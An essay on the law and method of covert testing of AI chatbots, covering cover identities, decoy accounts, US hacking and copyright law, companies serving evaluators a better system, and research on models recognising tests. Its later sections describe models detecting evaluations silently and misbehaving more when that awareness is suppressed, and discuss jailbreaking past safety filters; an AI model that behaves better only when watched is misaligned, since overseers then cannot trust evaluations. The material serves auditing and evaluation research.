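EU law provides for this kind of deception by public officials. Regulation 2017/2394, which has applied since January 2020, governs cooperation between national consumer protection authorities. Article 9 requires each member state to give its authorities the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary, and to inspect and test what they buy. An official could subscribe to an online service under an invented name to see whether the company lets her cancel. A member state may require the authority to go through a court to use some of its powers.

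Regulation 2019/1020 covers the authorities that check whether products on sale meet EU rules. Most of it has applied since July 2021. Article 14 lets these authorities acquire samples of a product, including under a cover identity, and take them apart to obtain evidence. A manufacturer who knew that an inspector wanted a toaster for testing could pick out a good one, so she buys it in a shop under another name to get the same toaster as other customers.

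Article 74 of the AI Act applies this second regulation to AI systems and lets authorities use the sampling power remotely. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 74 applies from 2 August 2026. Some of the duties that authorities will enforce apply later, so an official may have the power to test a system before the relevant duty binds its maker. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Article 75 gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the same powers as a national authority.

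It is unclear what counts as a sample of a chatbot, because its answers may vary with the user's age, the earlier conversation and the version of the model, whereas two toasters from the same production line are nearly identical. The nearest equivalent is probably an account that an official opens as an ordinary user would. A false age could then count as part of the official's cover identity. The Article does not mention inventing a suicidal crisis, and an authority planning to invent one would be wise to get legal advice first.

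None of this authorises a university or a charity to do the same, but a private tester can draw a modest argument from it. European legislators gave cover identities to officials who can already demand a company's documents and inspect its premises. They evidently thought that a company's answers to an announced inspector would sometimes be inadequate, and they decided that lying about the buyer's identity was an acceptable way to find out more.

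### State investigators who pose as children

State attorneys general in the United States have used decoy accounts to investigate technology companies, and they could use the same method on a chatbot. In the best-known example, New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 after investigators set up Facebook and Instagram accounts for invented children aged fourteen and under. The state said the accounts received sexual material and messages from adults looking for children. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million.

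That outcome is encouraging for the method, but the jury decided what Meta had done and was not asked to rule on decoys in general. The state also had much other evidence, including Meta's internal documents.

The same office sued Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, in September 2024. Its investigators had used a decoy account for a fourteen-year-old girl, and the state said that the app had recommended dangerous adults to her. Snap denied this in court, saying that the decoy had itself sent friend requests to suspicious accounts. People hope to avoid such disputes by leaving tests to officials. An official has no rival product to promote, but she may want to win her case, so a court needs a complete log of her actions as much as it would for any other tester.

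Officials have some clear advantages over private testers. They can compel a company to hand over records that show whether a decoy's experience was typical, and they can handle evidence that private testers should not. Federal law makes it a crime to possess sexual images of real children and has no general exception for research, so a charity that expected a decoy account to attract such images would run a serious legal risk. The case for leaving such tests to law enforcement seems close to conclusive.

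### What happens when the government changes its mind

The main objection to relying on public authorities is that they may lack the will, money or independence to test. HUD's recent history is a good case for judging this objection, because HUD has depended on private groups for most of its testing evidence.

The 1987 pilot that first paid these groups had $3 million and the Reagan administration's support. Congress made the programme permanent in 1992. On average, 62% of the money has gone to private enforcement grants, which pay for investigations, including tests. The rest has mostly gone to public education and building up new groups. A 2011 HUD study found that testing evidence was particularly valuable and came almost exclusively from cases that involved a funded group. It also found that the groups saved the government work by weeding out complaints without merit. The study appears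 in Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the lawsuit over HUD's latest plans.

On 2 July 2026, HUD published new funding notices for the 2025 and 2026 budgets. It offered no private enforcement grants from the 2025 money, even to groups partway through a three-year grant. It planned to spend about $46 million of the $56 million on roughly five large awards and the other $10 million on state and local agencies.

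HUD still intended to fund testing. Its notice for the large awards, *Fair Housing Initiatives Program*, set aside about $5 million for a national testing partnership, but would have changed who controlled the tests. HUD invited applications from universities, public interest law firms, religious liberty groups and trade associations, including organisations with no history of fair housing work. A landlords' association that tested its own members would conflict with the ban on economic interests. HUD would also have had the right to approve each recipient's plan of work and everything it produced.

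Existing groups would have struggled to apply. By law, each of these awards may cover no more than half of a recipient's budget in any year, and most of the groups have budgets of between $400,000 and $2 million. Judge Myong Joun, who heard the case in Boston, accepted that groups with budgets below $5 million could not qualify. The notice lists a lower minimum of $1 million a year for three of the five awards, but that still implies a budget of at least $2 million, which would have excluded most of the groups.

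HUD called its plan a modernisation. In Joun's summary, HUD argued that the awards had become formulaic and less competitive, and had sometimes paid for activities that the law did not support. It wanted to address investigation backlogs, harder-to-detect forms of discrimination and new technology in the housing market. It also pointed out that earlier notices had favoured certain applicants too, for instance by giving extra points in 2022 for work related to climate change.

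HUD had a point about competition. The groups' own complaint describes the department's past treatment of enforcement grants as "akin to an entitlement program", and one of their witnesses said that groups that performed well "virtually always" received another grant. A programme run that way helps keep experienced testers but gives newcomers little chance.

But Joun could not see how five awards would broaden participation across the country. HUD said in an internal memorandum that the effect on existing recipients would be limited because most had years of support left, but the 2025 notices gave nothing to groups with continuing grants. HUD offered fuller reasons in August, but a court has to judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. Joun concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, and on 26 August he set aside the 2025 notices and ordered HUD to distribute that money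 under the previous year's structure. HUD did not respond to Reuters' request for comment (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*).

The order was temporary and did not affect the 2026 notices, which the National Fair Housing Alliance is also asking the court to set aside. HUD's *Fair Housing Initiatives Program Private Enforcement Initiative*, the listing for the 2026 enforcement grants, was still open after an update on 2 November. It offers about 13 grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million, with applications due by 1 January 2027. The groups say its rules exclude anyone who received an enforcement grant from the 2023 or 2024 budget, which would exclude many of the most experienced testers.

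A government can also weaken testing by paying late. *Trump's War on Fair Housing* (Covert, 2026) describes the Southwest Fair Housing Council in Arizona, whose three-year grant ran out in June 2025 before HUD had invited applications for the next one. The director laid off four of the eight staff. New grants arrived in April 2026, after a lawsuit, and the council hired three people, but in late August it was still not working at its earlier level. In Massachusetts, a fair housing centre told the court that without the 2025 money it would have to lay off about half of its eight full-time staff and stop taking new clients.

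According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026), the administration requested no money for the programme for 2026, but Congress funded it with support from both parties. The White House budget office then released none of the 2026 fair housing money until 28 July, almost ten months into the budget year. The letter comes from the administration's political opponents, but its dates are easy to check.

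An authority's priorities affect what testers look for as well as whether they get paid. In 2026 HUD proposed to remove its rules on disparate impact and leave the matter to the courts. Those rules cover practices that harm one group more than others, even without proof of intent. A landlord's screening software may well have that effect without anyone intending it. People can reasonably disagree about HUD's legal position, but officials who no longer apply a rule have little reason to send testers to find breaches of it.

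Article 70 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent some of these problems by requiring national authorities to act independently and governments to give them adequate staff and money. It is too early to know how well this will work, and several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. A country may also hesitate to investigate a large AI company that has its European headquarters there.

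The objection therefore seems decisive against giving officials a monopoly on covert tests. If HUD had been the only body that could test landlords or license others to do so, its July notices could have ended most local testing in a single summer, and few people outside government would have had the evidence to object. The objection is much weaker against rules on qualifications, because a group can follow them without HUD's permission. A charity that tests chatbots could train its testers, refuse money from the target's competitors, exclude anyone who had recently worked for the target, and publish its complete transcripts so that others could check its work. Legislators could also offer a safe harbour to testers who met such conditions, provided that the agency which decided who qualified did not also control their funding.

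## Whether breaking terms of service makes a covert test unlawful

A tester who gives false details on a sign-up form usually breaks the terms of service, but in the United States she probably does not commit a federal crime. She has still broken a contract, so the company can close her account and may be able to sue her. Her legal position gets much worse if she bypasses a technical barrier or comes back after the company has told her to stay out.

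Judge Posner left open whether a sign forbidding testers would have made ABC's test patients trespassers. A website's terms of service can forbid testers in the same way, and for years the US government maintained that violating such terms could be a crime.

### Invented job seekers on real hiring sites

The lawsuit closest to a covert AI test began in June 2016, when four professors and the publisher of the news site The Intercept sued the US Attorney General. They wanted to test websites for discrimination and feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acts for financial gain.

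Two of the professors, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, planned to have automated programs browse property websites in ways associated with people of different races, and record which homes each program was shown. The other two, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring sites rank job seekers differently by race, gender or age. They would run a correspondence test on an algorithm instead of an employer, by posting invented jobs, having invented job seekers apply, and seeing how the site's software ranked them.

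The Northeastern plan was unusually careful. Each invented job or profile would say that it was not real, so that nobody wasted time on it. This brought the plan about as close as a test with false personas can come to deceiving only software. The researchers would pay any fees the sites charged and delete the accounts afterwards. They had funding and a review board's approval, and they knew the plan would break the sites' terms, which banned false accounts.

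The government still would not rule out prosecuting the researchers. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section said he did not expect a prosecution over such harmless conduct, but testified that one was not impossible. Prosecutors had previously charged a woman who used a false Myspace profile to bully her daughter's teenage classmate, and one of the charges rested only on her breach of Myspace's terms. A judge eventually threw that case out.

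Judge John Bates first ruled on the researchers' case in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He found that the Act did not cover most of their plans, because the programs would only collect what any visitor could see. But he thought Mislove and Wilson would break the law by using false accounts to get information that the sites kept for registered users.

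But he allowed the two men to argue that the First Amendment protected them. In the 2012 case of a man who had lied about winning a military medal, the Supreme Court had held that a false statement does not lose its protection merely because it is false. The government had offered no evidence that prosecuting people just for giving false sign-up details would help prevent digital theft or trespass. Bates compared the public internet to the National Mall in Washington, where privately owned food trucks line the streets. The police can arrest a customer for breaking into a truck at night to look for the recipes, but not for telling the queue that the food is terrible.

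Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Bates held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. This narrower reading spared him from deciding whether the broad one violated the constitutional right to free speech. He reasoned that terms do not give people fair warning of what could send them to prison, because they are long, hard to follow, often changed, and sometimes in fine print. Treating violations as crimes would also let private companies write criminal law, "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Lenity, the principle that courts should resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, also supported the narrow reading.

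The point about fair warning helps a professional tester least. Mislove and Wilson had read the terms and admitted that they would break them, so they could hardly have claimed that the terms surprised them. The point about private lawmaking applies no matter how well the tester knows the terms.

Bates concluded that a user accesses a computer without authorisation only if she bypasses what he called an authentication gate, such as a password requirement that confirms she is entitled to enter. Mislove and Wilson would log in with passwords the sites had issued to their test accounts, so they would not bypass such a gate.

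A box that asks for a birthdate is probably not a gate in this sense, because it accepts whatever the user types. An adult who enters a thirteen-year-old's birthdate also typically gets a more restricted service than she would by telling the truth. Her case would be quite different if she posed as an employee of a vetted laboratory to reach a model that the developer offers only to such laboratories.

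### What the 2020 ruling left open

The EFF, a digital rights group, called the decision a resounding victory. Law professor Eric Goldman was also pleased, but said in his blog post *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* that he would not volunteer for the research team unless the websites cooperated.

His caution was reasonable. The district court said that breaking terms could still have civil consequences. It also declined to decide what happens after a site sends someone a cease-and-desist letter. Such a letter might make a public website off limits to that person. Goldman's blog calls this strange, since a letter that nobody agreed to would then have more legal effect than an agreed contract. But the letter plainly tells one named person to stay away, so it avoids the fair-warning problem that troubled Bates about terms of service.

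Bates also did not rule on the use of real people's details. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get into CareerBuilder, and his lawyers had to assure the court that he would not do so in the planned study. An AI tester who invents a teenage user therefore takes less legal risk than one who uses a real teenager's identity card.

Finally, the decision came from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. The researchers appealed even though they had won. They had only "one judge's opinion" and no order stopping the government from prosecuting them, according to *Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the ACLU of D.C., which represented them.

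### A police sergeant and a licence plate

They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance had offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate. Van Buren ran the search on his patrol-car computer with his own valid login, although his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

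The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, but not by using access he does have for a reason his employer forbids. Under this "gates-up-or-down" test, Van Buren had not exceeded his access, because his login entitled him to licence-plate records, however bad his motive.

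Barrett also thought the government's reading would make millions of people criminals, including anyone who uses a pseudonym on Facebook. She cited briefs about journalism and online civil rights testing, and testimony in Sandvig's case about harmless breaches of terms of service.

The ACLU slightly overstates *Van Buren* when it describes the decision as confirming its victory. The Court cited *Sandvig* for what the government had said about its power to prosecute, and did not rule on Bates's interpretation. In a footnote, it also declined to say whether contracts and policies can count as gates or only technical barriers can. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that it is therefore still uncertain whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter can close a gate. Its author, who often uses such research methods, is nonetheless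 less worried than before, because the Court's reasoning suggests a narrow reading. That seems right for terms of service, since letting every company's terms close a gate would bring back most of the consequences that Barrett found absurd.

*Van Buren* also makes it harder for companies to sue under the Act. A company normally has to show at least $5,000 in losses, and the Court said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A few dozen conversations with a chatbot do not cause that kind of harm, and neither does bad publicity, even if it costs the company far more than $5,000.

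### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a new charging policy under which creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough to justify federal charges. Mislove and Wilson had planned to do almost exactly that.

The Department of Justice's full policy, in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, applies the same approach to any online service, free or paid, that lets people register without human review. Most consumer chatbots fit this description. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if computer code, rather than a contract, divides the system into areas, and the person knowingly entered an area completely closed to them.

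Under the policy, prosecutors will treat a tester as unauthorised from the time a company expressly withdraws permission, for example in a clear letter that she receives and understands. Bates avoided this question. A researcher who gets such a letter should stop and call a lawyer before she opens another account.

Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make such products safer. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks other users' messages clearly qualifies. It is less obvious that a chatbot has a security flaw when it tells a teenager how to hide an eating disorder or ranks Black applicants lower, because the harm comes from what the chatbot says and doesn't make the company's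 computers any less secure.

HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, tried to close this gap. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to protect independent testing of whether AI is trustworthy, as it already protected security research. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that officials were reworking separate guidance for organisations that invite outsiders to report flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) But a copy of the charging policy archived in May 2026 was still dated May 2022 and did not mention AI.

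In December 2026 the department published a nine-page memo on AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo explains how the department expects corporations to use AI lawfully. That is a different subject from how outsiders may test it, so an AI tester must rely mostly on the policy's general rule about terms of service. That rule covers false personas fairly well. But by its own terms the policy creates no enforceable rights, so a later administration could withdraw it. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws.

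The law is also uncertain when an AI agent runs the test. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act because AI agents can break in without anyone intending it. A tester might tell an agent to hold a thousand conversations with a chatbot and later discover that it had guessed a password. Under the current policy, prosecutors would have to prove that she knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. She would have a good defence the first time this happened, but a much weaker one if she had read the logs and let the agent continue.

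### What AI companies' terms forbid

The major AI companies' terms restrict false identities, automation and attempts to get around safeguards, though in different ways. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 require "accurate and complete information" at registration and forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Google's terms of May 2024 list "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" as abuses of its services, except within its own testing programmes. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. Anthropic's usage policy of 2025 bans unauthorised jailbreaking to get harmful output, and its consumer terms generally forbid access by script except through its paid developer interface. Companies revise these documents often, so a tester should save the version in force on the day of the test.

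OpenAI's registration rule applies to what a user enters on the form, so a tester who signs up under her own name and real age, then tells the chatbot she is thirteen, may not break it. Housing testers observe a similar limit with rental applications. But protections for teenagers often depend on the age recorded on the account, so she would learn only how the chatbot treats an adult account whose user says she is a child. She might also lose the account, since some services, including Anthropic's Claude, accept only adults.

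### What a company can do without a prosecutor

A company's quickest response to unwelcome testing is to ban the tester. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed in late 2023 that it could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University in 2021 while they were studying its political advertising. In its 2018 *Sandvig* ruling, the district court noted that the researchers in that case were asking only to be safe from prosecution, and accepted that a site might still ban them or delete their accounts.

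A company can also sue for breach of contract, even if its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fails. A federal appeals court held that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But in November 2022 a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used false profiles. The companies settled the following month, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on collecting LinkedIn's data.

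Few testers resemble hiQ, which built its business on LinkedIn's data. When a researcher asks a chatbot a hundred questions under a false name, the company's direct loss is a little computing time. The company could lose much more if customers or advertisers left after reading her published report, and having to pay for those losses could ruin her, but courts have been reluctant to let companies recover them through contract claims.

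X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind the ChatGPT study. X said the Center had breached its terms of service by collecting posts, then published reports that cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that X wanted to punish the Center for its speech. X appealed. The court in *Food Lion* had similarly refused to let the supermarket recover sales it lost because of ABC's broadcast unless it met the strict standard for defamation.

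A court can also order a tester to stay off a service or delete what she collected, which might hurt a researcher more than a small award of damages. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. OpenAI has complained in court that the New York Times gathered evidence with prompts that broke OpenAI's terms, though that dispute is mainly about copyright.

Goldman's blog mentions another possible claim, trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. In California, where many AI companies are based, the claim requires actual harm to the system. The state's supreme court rejected such a claim in 2003 against a former Intel employee who had sent six rounds of critical e-mails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff, because the messages did not slow or damage its computers. A graduate student who sends an AI system one question five hundred times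 is unlikely to slow or damage it either.

When the deployer and the developer are different companies, the tester may have a contract only with the deployer. In that case, the developer could complain to the deployer, but it would need a ground other than breach of contract to sue the tester.

### Safety filters and copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of people who copy films, but companies have also used the section to threaten security researchers. An AI company could argue that its software is a copyrighted work and that a jailbreak circumvents the measures protecting it.

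Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department commented in support, according to HackerOne.

The researchers did not get their exemption, but the Copyright Office's explanation gave them some of what they wanted. The Office concluded that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. According to Alger (2024), it also stated that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. Alger quotes the founder of the security company Bugcrowd as saying that good-faith researchers can now use those techniques without fear of reprisal under the Act.

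A court might give weight to the Office's view but would not have to follow it. If the court disagreed, a tester would have no exemption to rely on, because the Office refused to grant one. Still, the Office's reading makes sense. A filter that stops a chatbot from describing a dangerous diet is there to protect the user, and a tester who gets past it by prompting obtains advice rather than a copy of the model. The risk would be greater if she broke the encryption on the model's files. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

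### Auditors under French law

European testers may have less legal protection. Using French law as their main example, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan conclude in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) that an outside auditor risks prosecution, whatever she finds, unless the law or the platform gives her a right to audit.

Le Merrer and colleagues also think that the design of an audit affects its value in court. An auditor can check a precise rule, such as whether a travel site lists flights by price as it promises. One broken promise is enough to prove her case. Or she can invent data to work out how an unknown algorithm behaves in general, which they consider weaker evidence and more useful to a whistleblower. But invented data avoids the risk that submitting real people's CVs breaks privacy law, which might lead a judge to refuse to look at her results.

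French law is more favourable to traditional discrimination tests, such as those campaigners have carried out at nightclub doors. Under a criminal code provision in force since 2006, discrimination is still an offence if the victim asked for the service only to prove the discrimination. The provision refers to persons who asked, so it applies more clearly to a real tester than to an invented applicant. It does not excuse an auditor who breaks into a computer system.

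### The legal position of each kind of test

The four acts that people call covert AI testing carry different risks. The table shows how US federal law probably treats each act when the tester has not received a cease-and-desist letter. Contract law varies somewhat by state.

| Act | Crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act? | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Using the service without mentioning the study | No | Close the account; sue only if the terms restrict research |
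| Inventing a persona | Probably not, if she uses her own login and nobody else's identity | Close the account; sue if she broke the terms, usually for a small loss |
| Breaking the terms without lying, for example with a script | Probably not | Close the account; sue for breach, with a stronger case if the traffic harms the service |
| Defeating a technical safeguard | Probably not for talking a chatbot past a refusal; yes for using a stolen password; quite possibly for returning after an express ban | Close the account; sue for breach; possibly sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201 |

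The entry on refusals is the least certain, because a safety filter is computer code and so resembles a gate more than a contract does. A filter usually differs from a gate, though, because it may refuse a question in one form and answer it in another, while the Justice Department's policy concerns areas of a computer that are closed to the user in all circumstances. The tester also stays in her own account and receives text that the model generates in response to her prompts. If those prompts made the chatbot reveal another customer's messages, she would be much closer to the kind of intrusion that is still criminal after *Van Buren*.

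### Whether a company may contract out of scrutiny

Some people think companies should not be able to forbid scrutiny in their terms at all. A landlord with a "no testers" sign would not gain the right to lie to Black visitors about vacancies, and it seems odd that a website should get more protection from a clause that hardly anyone reads. The *Sandvig* researchers complained that some sites' terms required permission before any research and that others banned users from criticising the site. A company with such terms could allow friendly studies and call unfriendly ones a breach of contract.

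US law already limits terms that stop customers from publishing reviews. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any standard contract term that stops customers from publishing reviews, performance assessments or similar analyses of a product. A ban on publishing assessments of a chatbot would probably fail under this law. But the law covers what a tester publishes, so it does not excuse giving false details on the sign-up form.

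Companies reply that a private service may choose its users. In *Sandvig* the government compared website owners to landowners, who have traditionally been free to keep people off private, non-commercial land. Judge Bates thought the comparison worked poorly for the internet, where people constantly move between sites that are open to everyone. It is also weak for a company that invites the whole public to open an account.

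The companies have a better argument. LinkedIn bans false accounts and tries to remove them, with good reason, since swindlers use them to cheat job seekers. A professor's false profile looks the same as a swindler's until somebody investigates. If courts refused to enforce such a ban whenever a user claimed to be doing research, swindlers would soon make the same claim.

The two sides are partly arguing about different clauses. A rule against false identities protects other users and applies to everyone, so a company should be free to enforce it by closing accounts, including a researcher's. A rule against testing or criticism mainly protects the company, and courts have much less reason to enforce it. They can refuse to enforce a contract term when a strong public policy outweighs it, and a civil rights tester could make that argument with some hope of success. The argument would be harder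 to make for someone who cannot name a law the chatbot might be breaking.

Even if courts accepted this distinction, companies could still exclude their critics. A company that closes a researcher's account can cite her false birthdate when its real objection is to her last report, and she can rarely prove otherwise. The law now gives her reasonable protection from prison, some from ruinous damages, and almost none from losing access to the system she wants to test.

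## Whether concealment is needed or advance permission would do

A landlord who knows that a visitor is a tester can show her every empty apartment, then resume turning people away after she leaves. If an AI company could similarly change its system's behavior during a test it knew about, the public would learn little from the test, and the tester would have good reason to conceal it. Otherwise, she could ask permission first and avoid deceiving anyone.

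A company that knows its AI system will be tested may give the evaluator a better system than its customers get. The model may also respond differently to prompts that look like a test, even if nobody at the company interferes. Hiding the test from the company prevents the special treatment but not the change in the model's responses.

### Evaluators who get a better system

A company that knows which account belongs to a tester can send that account's questions to a different model or put a stricter filter in front of them, even if it has no time to retrain the model. Volkswagen similarly installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The fraud began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

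A milder case occurred in AI in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second, far above the version Meta had released for download. Meta had called its entry experimental, so it did not exactly hide the difference, but anyone who chose the model for its ranking got a worse version.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only what the company shows her cannot detect carefully altered answers. They consider European rules under which a platform answers auditors through a special interface that it runs itself. Suppose its model accepts 50% of men and 12% of women. The auditor applies a rule of thumb from US employment law that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the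 higher one, and here it is only 24%. But the company can turn 32% of the women's rejections into acceptances on the audit interface alone. The women's rate there rises to about 40%, which passes, while customers still get the biased system. Asking more questions would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of the altered rate.

The auditor needs another source that the company does not control, so the researchers propose a two-source audit, which compares the official interface's answers with, for example, what the platform's ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match exactly. An audit interface might have a field for gender, for example, while the page where people submit their CVs shows only a name. The auditor then has to guess gender from first names, and the researchers' rule was right 94.2% of the time on French names. Wrong guesses make even an honest company look inconsistent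 in about seven cases out of 127, so the auditor suspects manipulation only when she finds clearly more than that.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this in a simulation, with a simple model that predicted people's incomes. The auditor had 750 queries. When she used 127 of them as cross-checks, she caught the deception 70% of the time, and with about 340 she caught it essentially every time. The method fails if the company supplies the error rate for the guesses, because it can overstate that rate and pass off its manipulation as error.

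The study involved no real company, and a chatbot's varied answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. The researchers do cite real discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and similar ones in Meta's advertising system. These show that official data can differ from what users see, though a bug can cause that as easily as a deliberate choice.

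The ordinary user's view is a good second source only if the company can't identify the auditor there too. The researchers suggest that auditors disguise their network addresses and imitate normal users. The need to avoid detection is the best argument for concealment, but it only justifies hiding that an account is the auditor's, which doesn't require an invented person. Volunteers could ask the auditor's questions through their own accounts, under their own names, and pass on the answers. The auditor needs a false persona only to learn how the service treats someone she can't safely recruit, such as a distressed thirteen-year-old.

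### Ten failures or forty

Suppose a tester sends the same 500 prompts to a chatbot by two routes. Through announced access, ten of the answers are dangerous, or 2%. Through ordinary accounts, forty are, or 8%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 attempts, and the true difference probably lies between 3 and 9 percentage points. (This assumes that the prompts are reasonably independent. If they are 500 rewordings of ten questions, the evidence is much weaker.)

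The two sets of prompts were identical, so the model could not have told from the wording alone which set came from an evaluator. Something about the route the prompts took caused the difference. The company may have favoured the evaluator, but anyone accusing it should first rule out several innocent explanations.

| Innocent cause | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The two routes use different versions of the model | Record the version with every answer and ask the company to confirm it |
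| The consumer app adds its own instructions or filters, and the developer interface does not | Use the same app for both |
| The company updated the system partway through | Alternate between the routes, in random order, over the same days |
| The accounts differ in age, country or subscription | Match them |
| The service remembers earlier conversations | Use new accounts and start each conversation afresh |
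| The company is trying out a new feature on some users | Spread the prompts over many accounts |

A randomised design deals with most of these causes. The tester opens forty ordinary accounts with the same details, picks twenty at random and tells the company about only those twenty. Each account sends 25 of the prompts. The only systematic difference between the groups is whether the company knows about them, just as the name is the only systematic difference between e-mails in a randomised test of landlords. She should compare whole accounts instead of single answers, since a company that treats an evaluator specially will probably do so for everything she asks. She can also repeatedly split the twenty undisclosed accounts into random halves and compare those. If the halves often differ by six points, the original gap is little evidence of special treatment.

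An innocent cause for the gap would mainly weaken the accusation of favouritism. Whatever the cause, 8% is the better estimate of what customers get. If testers with announced access used last month's version of the model, nobody cheated, but the 2% figure applies to a version that customers no longer use.

If both routes gave 2%, the tester could conclude that the company had probably not favoured her, but the model might still have recognised all 1,000 messages as a test.

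### Models that recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also give a model a conversation transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the method in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) and applied it to 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and chose the questions that worked best for that model.

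Both teams reported the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%. Li and colleagues found scores from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of the large American companies did better than its predecessors. The best score in the 2025 study was 83% overall, and 95% on tasks where the model worked as an agent.

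These figures measure how well a model can spot a test when asked to look for one. It might not look for one while helping a user, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. The real conversations in their study also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which they raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who searched transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would have concluded that the newer model was easier to fool.

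In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar mismatch in six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. By reading each model's internal activity, the researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones with accuracy well above chance. Yet when they gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

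How easily a model can recognize a test seems to depend heavily on the test's form. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without otherwise mentioning this. In one version, the sign appeared on 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests. It also appeared on about 15% of answers to real users, so it is a rough indicator, and a model trained this way may not resemble a commercial one. Still, a question worded the way a teenager would ask it probably looks less like a test than a page of exam questions does.

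### Better behaviour, worse behaviour or no change

Whether a model recognises a test matters to the tester only if it changes the model's answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk from the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes Anthropic's experiment on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company suppressed some internal signals that had grown stronger during safety training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. A tester who saw only the unaltered model would have overestimated how well it behaves.

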